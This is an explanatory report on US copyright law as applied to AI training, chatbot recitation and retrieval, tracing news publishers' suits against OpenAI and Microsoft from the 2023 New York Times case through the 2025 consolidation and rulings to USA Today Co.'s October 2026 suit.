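# The October 2026 USA Today Co. suit against OpenAI and the earlier news-publisher copyright cases in Manhattan

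## The law behind a newspaper's claim against an AI company

On 8 October 2026 USA Today Co. and 13 affiliated newspaper publishers sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT (PayAuthors, *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI*, 2026). They filed in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan, alleging that OpenAI used reporting from 19 publications without permission (Goodman and Sonka, *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*, 2026). Other newspapers had already accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on news it should have paid for, and Law360 headlined its story *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*.

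These suits rest on the federal copyright statute, Title 17 of the United States Code. Congress enacted most of it in 1976, without language models in mind. A language model is the program behind a chatbot, and it learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous collection of existing writing. Lawyers on both sides have to fit what these systems do into the statute's older categories, which works better for some parts than for others.

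### One article, three acts

Suppose that on 1 March 2021 an invented newspaper, the Millbrook Courier, publishes a 900-word article by its staff reporter Ana Reyes on why inspectors closed the Tanner Street bridge. The web page carries a headline, her byline, a copyright notice and a link to the paper's terms of use. Copyright attaches as soon as Reyes has written the article, and the Courier owns the copyright because she wrote it as an employee. The copyright covers her wording and arrangement. Nobody owns the facts (two cables have corroded, and the bridge will stay closed until June), so a rival paper or a chatbot may repeat them.

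In April 2021 an AI developer sends out a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves what it finds, and the crawler downloads the page. The developer's software strips out the menus and advertisements, stores the remaining text in a training dataset with a vast number of other pages, and runs the dataset through the model, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly with each passage. This process makes several copies of the article: the download, the cleaned text, and the temporary copies on the training machines. The Courier can allege infringement based on those copies alone, even if no user ever sees any of Reyes's piece. Whether the finished model is itself another copy is a harder question, because it stores numbers rather than sentences, but the Courier could argue that it is one if the model can recite the article.

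A publisher can also complain about recitation. In 2024 a user pastes Reyes's opening sentence into the developer's chatbot, asks for the rest, and gets the next 300 words almost exactly. Models are most likely to do this with passages that appeared many times in their training data. The alleged infringement here is the answer, a copy that reaches a member of the public. If the chatbot had reported in different words that inspectors found corrosion, it would have taken only facts. Close paraphrase falls somewhere between the two, and the lawyers would probably argue about it most.

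Then, in 2025, another user asks why the Tanner Street bridge is closed. The chatbot runs a search, fetches the Courier's page, and gives the model the page's text along with the question, and the model writes an answer from that text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It does not depend on training, so it works even if the article went online that morning or the developer deleted every Courier story from its training data. A publisher may object to the copy the system fetches, to any copy it keeps in a search index, and to the answer if it follows Reyes's wording. RAG is also the use most likely to save a reader a visit to the Courier's site.

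### Whose infringement it is

Under section 501 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, anyone who violates one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights is an infringer. Those rights include copying the work, adapting it, distributing it and displaying it publicly. Anyone who does one of these things themselves, without permission, commits direct infringement. The Courier does not have to show that the developer knew the article was under copyright or meant any harm. A court considers the developer's state of mind later, when it sets the damages.

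The crawler's download fits this definition easily, because the developer made the copy. It is less clear who copied the recited article. One view is that the developer did, because its machine printed the 300 words, which would make it a direct infringer. Another is that the user did, by typing the prompt into the developer's tool. On that view, the developer could be liable only for the user's infringement, and copyright law provides two grounds for such liability.

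The test for contributory infringement has changed. Courts used to ask, roughly, whether the defendant had knowingly caused, induced or materially contributed to another person's infringement, and publishers who sued before 2026 wrote their complaints to meet that test. The Supreme Court narrowed it on 25 March 2026 in a case about an internet provider, which SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* lists as a 9-0 judgment. Cox had received at least 163,148 notices of infringement in two years and had terminated 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the justices held that Cox was not contributorily liable. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider must intend that people use its service to infringe,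 so knowing that some customers do is no longer enough. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the new test was too narrow and inconsistent with the Court's precedents.

This is bad news for the Courier. A chatbot has many lawful uses, so the "tailored" route seems almost unavailable, and the paper would need evidence that the developer encouraged people to extract articles from the chatbot. Morrison Foerster expects the decision to shift attention back to direct liability, which it did not address.

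A defendant is vicariously liable for another's infringement if it had the right and ability to stop the infringement and gained financially from it, whether or not it knew. The Supreme Court did not take up this theory in Cox. The appeals court had already thrown out the jury's vicarious verdict because Cox had not profited from the infringement itself. A chatbot developer can filter what its system prints, so control should be easier for the Courier to prove than profit. Subscribers pay for the chatbot, but the paper would have to connect that money to infringing answers.

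### The byline and the notice

Publishers also sue over the information attached to an article. Section 1202 of Title 17, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, protects this copyright management information (CMI). The CMI for Reyes's article is the headline, her name, the Courier's name, the copyright notice, the terms of use, and any links or identifying numbers that lead to those details.

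Two kinds of claim matter here. Section 1202(b)(1) covers intentionally removing or altering CMI. The Courier would bring this claim if the developer's cleaning software had cut the byline and copyright line along with the advertisements. Section 1202(b)(3) covers distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed its CMI without authority. This claim would fit a case where the chatbot prints 300 words of the article without naming Reyes or the Courier.

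Both claims have a demanding second mental element. Besides intending the removal or knowing of it, the defendant must have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that its act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". A developer can reply that it dropped the footer because footers are useless for training, and that it never considered hiding anything. It can also argue that 300 words generated by a chatbot are not a copy from which anyone removed a byline. The success of such replies has varied from case to case.

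### Fair use

A developer that admits to copying an article can still win if the copying was fair use. Section 107 of Title 17 lists four factors for a court to weigh. The House committee that reported the 1976 copyright bill wrote that no general definition of fair use was possible and that courts must decide each case on its own facts.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts mostly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. The developer will argue that Reyes wrote her article to inform people about a bridge, while the developer copied it to teach a machine how English works. That argument is much weaker for retrieval, because the chatbot is also informing people about the bridge.

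The second factor is the nature of the work. Courts protect fiction more strongly than factual writing, and unpublished work more strongly than published, so a published news report gets weaker protection on both counts. The third factor is how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was. Training takes all 900 words, but that need not defeat a fair use defense. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes the US Copyright Office's guidance of May 2025, which does not bind courts. Under that guidance, copying a whole work may be tolerable where it serves a transformative purpose and effective guardrails keep protected text out of the answers.

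The last factor is the effect of the use on the market for the work or on the work's value. The Courier might point to readers who no longer click through and to licence fees it never received. The Copyright Office has endorsed, as a possibility, a broader theory called market dilution, in which AI-written text floods the market and depresses sales of the human writing used to train the model.

Judges have weighed these factors differently. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected the fair use defence of ROSS Intelligence, which had copied summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool. The court relied heavily on market harm and stressed, as Cleary Gottlieb note, that ROSS's tool did not involve generative AI. In April 2025 it cleared the way for an early appeal to the Third Circuit on fair use, an issue it called hard. Two California judges ruled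 for AI developers on training in June 2025. In a suit by book authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called training "spectacularly" transformative and held it fair, but he did not excuse copies from pirate sites that the company allegedly kept as a permanent library. Days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had no evidence that its model reproduced their books or cost them sales. He also refused to count lost licence fees for training, reasoning that authors have no right to monopolise the market for a transformative use.

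None of this settles the Courier's case. Both California rulings concerned models that did not substantially reproduce the books in their answers, whereas the Courier has a user who was shown 300 words of its text. Neither ruling binds a Manhattan judge, who must follow the Second Circuit. Cleary Gottlieb point to that court's 2025 opinion in Romanova v. Amilus, where Judge Pierre Leval treated market harm chiefly as a question of substitution, meaning whether the new use puts the original's protected expression before the public for a purpose that is not transformative. Under that approach, training a model on articles would be easier to defend than reproducing them in its answers. Judge Alsup's split between training copies and library copies also shows that a court can find one use of an article fair and another unfair.

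A developer can also rely on fair use to contest the CMI claims, by arguing that if copying the article was lawful, there was no infringement for the missing byline to conceal. Judge Chhabria accepted that reasoning in Meta's case.

### What an infringed article is worth

A copyright owner who wins may recover its actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement. For a single article, the losses might be a few dollars in licence fees and nearly impossible to prove. Section 504 of Title 17 therefore lets the owner choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work instead, at any time before final judgment. If the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, the court may award up to $150,000 per work. The court may award as little as $200 per work if the infringer proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing.

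Statutory damages are awarded per work, and this matters more than the range of the award. Even if the developer had copied Reyes's article into five datasets and reproduced it for a thousand users, the Courier would collect only one award for it. The statute also treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work. A newspaper issue is a compilation of articles, so a developer will want the court to count issues, while a publisher will want it to count articles. If the developer copied an issue containing forty articles, counting by article would give the publisher forty awards instead of one.

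Section 1203 of Title 17 sets separate statutory damages for CMI violations, from $2,500 to $25,000 each. A court may award up to triple that against a defendant that violates the CMI rules again within three years of a judgment against it. The court may also reduce or cancel the award if the violator proves that it had no reason to know it was breaking the law. The minimum is more than three times the ordinary minimum for infringement, and it applies to each violation rather than each work, which leaves room to argue about how many violations occurred.

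Besides awarding money, a court may issue an injunction and, in a final judgment, order the destruction of infringing copies, which for an AI developer could mean a dataset. Under section 505, it may also order the losing side, whether publisher or AI company, to pay the winner's attorney's fees.

### Why the registration date matters

Copyright exists without registration, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. The Courier can register just before it files suit, but waiting that long can limit what it recovers. Under Section 412, an owner can't get statutory damages or attorney's fees for an infringement that began after publication and before registration, unless it registered within three months of first publication. The House committee added this grace period with "newsworthy or suddenly popular works" in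 mind, since someone may copy them before the owner has had a fair chance to register.

The Courier published the article on 1 March 2021, and the crawler copied it in April. If the paper registered the article on 20 May, it keeps every remedy, even though the copying came first. If it waited until January 2026, when it was preparing to sue, it can recover only the actual damages and profits it can prove for the training copies, instead of an award that might have reached $150,000. It could argue that the chatbot's later uses were new infringements, but those also began before it registered, and the developer would argue that they only continued what had started in 2021.

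Section 412 restricts damages under section 504 and fees under section 505, but it does not mention section 1203. Based on the text, a publisher with years of unregistered articles can still seek $2,500 or more for each CMI violation, which partly explains why news companies bring claims over missing bylines.

### Three years to sue

Section 507(b) of Title 17 bars a civil action unless the owner starts it "within three years after the claim accrued". The limit also covers CMI claims, because they arise under the same title. If the Courier sues in January 2026, its claims over the 2024 recitation and the 2025 retrieval are in time, since each infringing act ordinarily starts a new three-year period. The training copies date from April 2021, so the claim over them expired in April 2024 if it accrued on the day of the download.

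The statute does not define "accrued" or mention discovery. The discovery rule comes from the courts. In Psihoyos v. John Wiley & Sons (2014), the Second Circuit held that a copyright claim accrues when the owner discovers the infringement, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that this was correct in Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy (2024). Under the discovery rule, the question for the Courier is what it knew or should have found out before January 2023. It helps the paper that crawlers are hard to notice and that developers have often kept their training data secret. Press coverage of chatbots' training data, or a dataset that anyone could have searched for the Courier's web address, would help the developer.

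## The first news suits and their transfer to one judge, December 2023 to April 2025

When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, two groups of book authors were already suing over the same models in the same Manhattan court. The Authors Guild, which led one of the groups, welcomed the newspaper's suit. The authors had brought class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many others. The Times and the news publishers that followed it in 2024 sued only for themselves.

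The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023), filed by lawyers from Susman Godfrey and Rothwell Figg, accused OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of articles to build products that compete with the paper. It named several related OpenAI companies as defendants and treated Microsoft as a partner in the copying. Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI, ran the cloud computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and used those models in its own chatbot, Bing Chat, which it had recently renamed Copilot. The Times objected to retrieval as well as training. It alleged that the chatbots used Microsoft's Bing search index, which holds copies of Times pages, to write answers much longer and more detailed than an ordinary search result.

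The suit's seven counts included copyright infringement and the removal of copyright management information, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra. The Times wrote that the defendants owed it "billions of dollars" but gave no exact figure. It was in a stronger position than most publishers because it owned over 3 million registered works. It had spent months trying to negotiate a deal with the two companies before it sued.

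### How the Times got GPT-4 to recite its articles

OpenAI had kept the training data for GPT-4 secret, so the Times looked for evidence in the model's answers. In an exhibit to the complaint, The New York Times (2023) presented a hundred tests. For each one, the testers gave GPT-4 the opening of an article and had it write the rest. They printed the model's version beside the real ending, with the matching text in red.

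One test used a June 2020 article about Russian bounties for attacks on coalition troops in Afghanistan. The prompt was the article's first 21 words, which ended mid-sentence. GPT-4 finished the sentence and continued for about 180 words, covering the Russian unit's earlier operations in Europe, the number of Americans killed in combat in 2019, and the responses White House officials had considered. The only difference from the published text was a missing "that". The article's copyright registration took effect within three months of publication, so the late-registration bar on statutory damages would not apply to it.

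GPT-4 is very unlikely to have guessed 180 words of a news report that precisely, so the test is good evidence that it was trained on the article's text. The paper's lawyers went further. In a passage of the complaint that HackerNoon has reposted, they argued that the memorised articles are themselves unauthorised copies, held inside the model.

OpenAI (2024) replied in a blog post on 8 January that regurgitation, its word for this kind of repetition, was a "rare bug". It accused the Times of manipulating the prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts. OpenAI argued that even prompts like that don't usually produce such results, so the paper had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. It also said that the articles were years old and that other websites had copied them, which makes memorisation more likely. OpenAI added that its terms of use forbid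 this kind of prompting, and that the Times had repeatedly refused to share examples during their negotiations.

The exhibit supports part of this. In its first example, an article about why Apple makes iPhones abroad, the prompt is more than 200 words long. But the Russian example needed only 21 words, and another, about the facial recognition company Clearview, needed seven. The charge of cherry-picking is harder to assess, because the exhibit's introduction describes the method but doesn't give the number of attempts behind the hundred examples.

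The failure rate matters little to the claim that OpenAI copied articles for training, since a single close match is enough to suggest that it copied a particular article. OpenAI responded to that claim by defending training as fair use and did not deny the copying. Fortune (2024) quoted Ian Crosby of Susman Godfrey, who represents the Times, as saying that the blog post "concedes that OpenAI used The Times's work". The failure rate matters much more to the argument that ChatGPT takes readers away from the paper. Few people who already have half an article would go to a chatbot for the rest, although a reader stopped by a paywall might.

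### Two suits over missing bylines

On 28 February 2024 Raw Story and AlterNet jointly filed another suit in Manhattan, and The Intercept filed its own. The civil rights firm Loevy & Loevy represented all three digital outlets. They pleaded only CMI claims and did not claim copyright infringement, so their case was legally quite different from that of the Times, although the headline on the Associated Press report called it nearly identical. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI sued again, now by The Intercept, Raw Story, AlterNet. (Complaints)* (2024), a blog post from the same day, described the omission of infringement claims as very surprising.

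The digital outlets brought claims over copyright management information (CMI) because these do not require copyright registration. Raw Story's *Complaint* (2024) described the cost of registration as often prohibitive. Bauder (2024), in *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that digital outlets could not register their articles in bulk as the Times could. Raw Story and AlterNet had together published more than 400,000 pieces.

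Raw Story and AlterNet sued only OpenAI, on a single count of removing CMI. They left Microsoft out because of a news partnership, according to Bauder. The Intercept's *Complaint* (2024) named both companies, with one count for removal and one for distribution against each. In the distribution counts, The Intercept alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had passed stripped copies of its articles to each other while developing ChatGPT. Those counts did not concern what ChatGPT shows its users.

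Neither complaint quoted an answer in which ChatGPT repeated one of the outlets' articles. The lawyers and a data scientist relied on what was publicly known about OpenAI's older models. OpenAI had trained those on WebText and WebText2, which it built from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and on Common Crawl, a scrape of much of the internet. Others had since built approximate versions of these datasets, and Raw Story and AlterNet found thousands of their articles there without author, title or copyright notice. The Intercept reported the same of its own work. All three also argued that a model trained on articles with bylines would have learned to supply bylines.

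A rebuilt dataset is weaker evidence than a page of red text because it shows what the rebuilders' software removed, and only indirectly what OpenAI's software did. To show that OpenAI had reason to know the removal would help or hide infringement, the outlets pointed to its licences with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, and to the tools it released in late 2023 that let publishers block its crawler. They argued that a company that buys licences and offers an opt-out knows it needs permission. OpenAI said in its January blog post that it offered the opt-out to be a good citizen and had no legal duty to do so.

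Nieman Lab (2024) observed that other small publications might copy the approach if it worked, though many newsrooms can't afford to go to court. Loevy & Loevy was better known for police brutality and wrongful conviction cases. Its partner Matthew Topic had built a practice representing smaller newsrooms in public-records disputes.

### The Daily News and its sister papers

The next suit, filed on 30 April 2024, was much closer to that of the Times. Eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital sued OpenAI and Microsoft: the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel, the Sun-Sentinel in Florida, the Mercury News in San Jose, the Denver Post, the Orange County Register and the Pioneer Press in Minnesota. Until then the Times had been the only major newspaper to sue an AI company for copyright infringement, according to Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers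 sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024), while publishers such as the Financial Times had accepted paid deals. Rothwell Figg, one of the two law firms acting for the Times, represented all eight papers.

Daily News' *Complaint* (2024) contains firmer evidence about the training data than the February suits. OpenAI had published a list of the websites in the original WebText, and the eight papers' sites accounted for 145,220 entries, ranging from 44,134 for the Daily News to 6,130 for the Pioneer Press. The papers also counted at least 124 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from their sites in C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Their lawyers argued that OpenAI valued this kind of material highly because it gave WebText2 a weight of 22% in GPT-3's training mix, though WebText2 supplied less than 4% of the tokens available for training.

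To support their CMI claims, the newspapers could name the two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that OpenAI had used to extract the text of web pages for WebText. Dragnet's designers had written that such extraction aims to separate the main content from menus, advertisements, "copyright notices and the like". That statement is direct evidence of removal, which the February plaintiffs lacked, but it also helps OpenAI because it makes the removal look like a routine part of cleaning up text.

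To show that the models repeat articles, the Daily News and the other plaintiffs followed the Times in printing memorised passages, one from each of the eight papers. They also gave examples of Copilot reproducing articles it had retrieved rather than memorised. On 22 March 2024 the Denver Post published an article about a coming lunar eclipse, and two days later Copilot displayed the whole text without a prominent link to the Post's website. The training data for GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model the papers named, ended in December 2023, so Copilot must have retrieved the article.

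OpenAI's answer to the Times does not fit this example well. The article was two days old, so years of copying by other websites could not explain the output. The lawyers do seem to have asked for specific articles, since they pointed out one prompt that did not identify the article Copilot copied. But asking a search tool for a named article is fairly ordinary, and much less contrived than pasting in half of the text. Copilot was also Microsoft's product, so these examples were more dangerous to Microsoft than to OpenAI. For ChatGPT, the papers relied partly on customised versions in OpenAI's own store, including one called "Remove Paywall".

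They brought eight counts:

- direct infringement, by both companies;
- vicarious infringement;
- contributory infringement by Microsoft, for helping OpenAI to infringe;
- contributory infringement by both companies, in case a court decided that users were the ones who copied the articles in the chatbots' answers;
- removal of CMI and distribution of works without it;
- unfair competition, for free-riding on time-sensitive news;
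- dilution of trademarks under federal law;
- dilution and injury to business reputation under New York law.

The contributory infringement counts follow the test that courts used before Cox. After Cox, the paywall tools may be the best evidence for those counts, because they are the closest thing in the complaint to a service tailored to infringement.

Only four of the papers joined the two dilution counts, which concern false statements rather than copying. ChatGPT had falsely told a user that the Chicago Tribune recommended an infant lounger that had been linked to deaths and recalled in 2021. In another test, a GPT model invented research on smoking as a cure for asthma, supposedly published by the Denver Post.

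The eight papers asked for statutory damages, an injunction, and the destruction of every model and training set that contains their work. They held more than 73,000 copyright registrations, but these covered newspaper issues rather than individual articles, which could limit the number of damages awards. Daily News' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), in a marked-up copy filed that June, names the same eight plaintiffs.

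### The Center for Investigative Reporting

On 27 June 2024 the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind the magazine Mother Jones and the programme Reveal, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Its lawyers, Loevy & Loevy, also represented the three digital outlets, but this time they pleaded copyright infringement as well as the removal of copyright management information (CMI), according to HackerNoon's *Center for Investigative Reporting Sues OpenAI in New York Federal Court* (2024).

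The main evidence was again WebText. The Center found 16,793 separate Mother Jones web addresses in training sets of that kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Accused of Lifting Journalism to Train AI* (2024), and it accused the companies of having "copied, used, abridged, and displayed" its work. The word "abridged" reflects the suit's distinctive focus, which AP's *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for ‘exploitative’ copyright infringement* described as the threat from AI-written summaries. Chatbots summarise the news constantly, so a claim about summaries covers more of their output than one about verbatim copying, but it is harder to win because nobody owns the facts.

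Monika Bauerlein, the Center's chief executive, said in a statement Loevy + Loevy published that the two companies had never asked for permission or offered payment, unlike other organisations that license the Center's material.

### OpenAI asks for California

By the autumn of 2024, five news suits were pending before three judges in Manhattan, and lawyers were arguing about whether to combine them. Law360's *The Center for Investigative Reporting, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* reported that in October lawyers for some of the media plaintiffs warned the court against "forcing too many cooks into the same kitchen", saying that merging the cases would rush discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

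In December OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation to send all the copyright suits in the country over its models to one judge in the Northern District of California, its home district. It argued that it had designed and trained the models there and that most of the relevant documents were there, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* (2025). The panel is a group of federal judges who can send similar cases from different districts to a single judge. That judge then handles everything before trial, including summary judgment, while each case remains separate. Lawyers call this arrangement a multidistrict litigation, or MDL.

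The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025), filed on 3 April, lists twelve actions. Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists the judges who were handling them at the time.

| Plaintiffs | Actions | Court and judge before the order |
|---|---|---|
| Book authors | Tremblay, Silverman, Chabon | Northern District of California, Martínez-Olguín |
| YouTube creators | Millette | Northern District of California, Davila |
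| Book authors | Authors Guild, Alter, Basbanes | Southern District of New York, Stein |
| News publishers claiming infringement | The New York Times, Daily News, Center for Investigative Reporting | Southern District of New York, Stein |
| News publishers with CMI claims only | Raw Story | Southern District of New York, McMahon |
| News publishers with CMI claims only | The Intercept | Southern District of New York, Rakoff |

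Only the Millette plaintiffs supported OpenAI's request. Microsoft was content with either California or Manhattan. Every other plaintiff who responded opposed centralisation. The news publishers proposed, as a fallback, an MDL in Manhattan for their five cases alone. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation called this a "nonstarter" because the five cases were already in one district and the statute applies only to cases in different districts.

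The plaintiffs mainly objected that the cases were too different. The novelists complained about training, the newspapers complained about both training and the chatbots' output, and Raw Story and The Intercept had no infringement claim. The panel acknowledged these differences but did not think they mattered much before trial. All twelve cases would need the same evidence about how OpenAI and Microsoft built and trained their models, probably from the same experts, and a judge could put different kinds of claims on separate tracks.

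The plaintiffs also argued that an MDL was unnecessary because Judge Stein and Judge Martínez-Olguín were already coordinating discovery informally. They added that it came too late, since the authors' and newspapers' cases were well advanced. The panel praised the coordination but was unimpressed by the progress. The lawyers had taken four depositions (sworn interviews with witnesses), and the class actions alone would need at least forty more. The two sides had not agreed on a way to avoid questioning the same witnesses twice, and they had spent much of the hearing blaming each other for that failure.

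The plaintiffs also objected that OpenAI had given up the right to request an MDL in a January 2024 agreement in the New York class actions. The panel declined to interpret that agreement, because it could order centralisation on its own initiative whatever the parties had promised.

The panel agreed with OpenAI that the cases belonged together and sent them to Manhattan. Eight of the twelve were already there, and Microsoft and several plaintiffs had either suggested the district as a second choice or not opposed it. Six of those eight were before Judge Sidney Stein, who had run a multidistrict litigation (MDL) before, and he and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had already spent a great deal of time on them. The order moved the four California cases to New York. The Raw Story and Intercept cases, already in the district, also came under Judge Stein. The combined proceeding became In re OpenAI,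 Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation, No. 25-md-3143 (the OpenAI MDL).

OpenAI got the centralisation it wanted, but in New York rather than the location it had argued for. Lawyers and academics consulted by Bloomberg Law disagreed about how much the location would hurt the company. Mark Lemley of Stanford saw "significant risk" for OpenAI in concentrating the cases in New York, and Judge Stein had already ruled against it on some of the news publishers' claims. Tyler Ochoa of Santa Clara University thought Second Circuit law might suit OpenAI better than people expected. In 2015 that court held that Google could lawfully copy whole books to make them searchable, which Ochoa considered a close factual parallel. The newspapers would presumably reply that the cases differ because Google's search tool did not write articles.

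Judge Stein's earlier fair use decisions have gone both ways. Chat GPT Is Eating the World picks out two. In 2008 he refused to block a documentary that used 15 seconds of John Lennon's "Imagine", because the film-makers would probably succeed with a fair use defence. In 2017 he ruled against the artist Richard Prince, who had reused a photograph taken from Instagram. Both cases involved far less copying than the OpenAI suits.

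Peter Henderson of Princeton told Bloomberg Law that centralisation would make pretrial rulings more consistent but give plaintiffs fewer chances to find a winning set of arguments. Losing those chances mattered to the news publishers because Judges McMahon and Rakoff had already disagreed about very similar CMI claims. From April 2025, a publisher in the MDL could make its case only to Judge Stein before any appeal.

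### The lawyers in charge

Judge Stein chose a few lawyers to speak for the MDL's many plaintiffs in an order of 22 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025). The lead and co-lead counsel were Ian Crosby and Davida Brook of Susman Godfrey, Steven Lieberman and Jennifer Maisel of Rothwell Figg, Matthew Topic of Loevy & Loevy, and Lance Koonce of Klaris Law. He gave the class-action plaintiffs until 28 May to propose their own.

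The appointments left the firms that had filed the first news suits largely in charge of the news side. Susman Godfrey and Rothwell Figg had filed the Times suit, Rothwell Figg had also filed the Daily News suit, which Lieberman signed, and Loevy & Loevy had filed the other three. Rothwell Figg later filed the USA Today suit in October 2026, so USA Today Co. had lawyers who had been litigating against OpenAI in the same court for almost three years.

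## Which claims survived the judge's rulings, April 2025 to autumn 2026

On 4 April 2025, a day after the panel filed its transfer order, Judge Stein ruled on motions by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss parts of the suits by the Times, the Daily News papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting. On such a motion, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible claim, so a publisher whose claim survives still has to prove it. If the judge dismisses a claim without prejudice, the publisher may try again with better facts, while a dismissal with prejudice ends the claim in that court.

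The Southern District of New York's opinion in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) leaves the central accusation almost entirely intact because the defendants barely challenged it. Except for the oldest copying, they did not ask Judge Stein to dismiss the claims that they had copied articles for training or that their chatbots reproduced articles. They also did not challenge the vicarious infringement claims, and concentrated instead on the publishers' other claims.

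### Copying from before 2021

OpenAI argued that the three-year limit barred the Times and the Daily News papers from suing over the training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which dated from 2019 and 2020. Under the discovery rule, OpenAI had to show that the Times knew or should have known of the copying by 27 December 2020, and that the Daily News papers knew or should have known by 30 April 2021. It relied heavily on the Times's own journalism. In November 2020, Times reporter Cade Metz had written that OpenAI trained its models on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. OpenAI also cited a May 2020 Microsoft article about models that learned from billions of public web pages.

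Judge Stein did not think this was enough. The Times could not have learned from an article about the internet in general that OpenAI had copied its work in particular, and copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet. He also rejected OpenAI's suggestion that a sophisticated publisher should have acted sooner, because the Second Circuit had declined in 2024 to apply a stricter rule to sophisticated owners. He added that discovery might still show that the papers had known earlier.

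A publisher suing in October 2026 would be in a weaker position because its cut-off date falls in October 2023. Judge Stein reasoned in part that OpenAI became a household name only when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost a year before the new cut-off. OpenAI would still have to identify something specific that should have prompted the publisher to look for its own articles. Claims over any copying after October 2023 are in time regardless.

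### Whether a missing byline is an injury

The publishers with CMI claims had the more basic problem of showing a concrete injury, without which nobody can sue in federal court. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that the injury must closely resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. It ruled that plaintiffs could not sue over errors in credit files that TransUnion had never sent to anyone. OpenAI similarly argued that removing a byline from a training copy injured no one if nobody outside the company saw that copy.

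Judge Colleen McMahon accepted that argument in November 2024 and dismissed the Raw Story and AlterNet suit. She found that the removal caused no concrete harm with a close enough historical parallel, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *In Re: OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Nover reported in *OpenAI scores a copyright win in court* that she dismissed the suit without prejudice, so the outlets could try again to establish standing.

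Two weeks later, on 21 November, Judge Jed Rakoff allowed The Intercept to pursue its removal claim against OpenAI. He had already let the outlet replace its first complaint, which he thought lacked detail. In the new version, The Intercept counted 6,484 of its web addresses in OpenAI's list for WebText and included three ChatGPT answers that repeated parts of its articles.

In an opinion that FindLaw publishes as *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*, Judge Rakoff argued mainly that American courts have protected authors' property in their work since the founding, and that the DMCA simply "adds another stick to the bundle". He also relied on the statute's second mental element, which connects every violation to the harm that copyright law has always addressed. He thought the defendants' best reply was that The Intercept was really asserting an interest in credit, which American law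 has traditionally not protected. He answered that an injury can resemble two older ones, and that one close match was enough.

In his April opinion Judge Stein agreed with Judge Rakoff, explaining that TransUnion had compared an error in a credit file with defamation, which requires someone to publish the false statement. He found copyright infringement the right comparison for CMI, and a person can infringe by copying something in private.

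Raw Story and AlterNet, whose case was now before Judge Stein, asked him to reconsider Judge McMahon's ruling in light of his own, and he refused. Loeb & Loeb explain that her order was final, so a court could reopen it only in "extraordinary circumstances", which did not include a disagreement between two trial judges or the wish for consistency within an MDL. The proper remedy was an appeal to the Second Circuit. A new publisher before Judge Stein can expect him to find that it has standing, although a Second Circuit ruling could change that.

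### The details a CMI claim needs

The Times had standing to bring its removal claim, but Judge Stein dismissed it without prejudice. The Times had argued that OpenAI must have stripped bylines and copyright notices from the training data because GPT-4's recitations lacked them. Judge Stein pointed out that the recitations were only excerpts, so they could have lacked bylines that were in the training copies. The complaint also contained little detail about how the removal happened.

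The Daily News papers and the Center kept their removal claims against OpenAI because they had named Dragnet and Newspaper, the programs that OpenAI used to extract text for WebText. The Center, which gave the fullest account, alleged that Newspaper could have saved authors and titles, but that OpenAI chose not to use that function so that the results would match Dragnet's. It also argued that OpenAI's data scientists must have known what the programs left out. On the second mental element, Judge Stein accepted that the removal could conceal OpenAI's own infringement as well as make infringement by users easier. OpenAI can still argue at trial that it was only tidying up text, but that argument could not defeat the claims at this stage.

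Judge Stein dismissed the removal claims against Microsoft in all three suits without prejudice. Judge Rakoff had already dismissed The Intercept's removal claims against Microsoft with prejudice.

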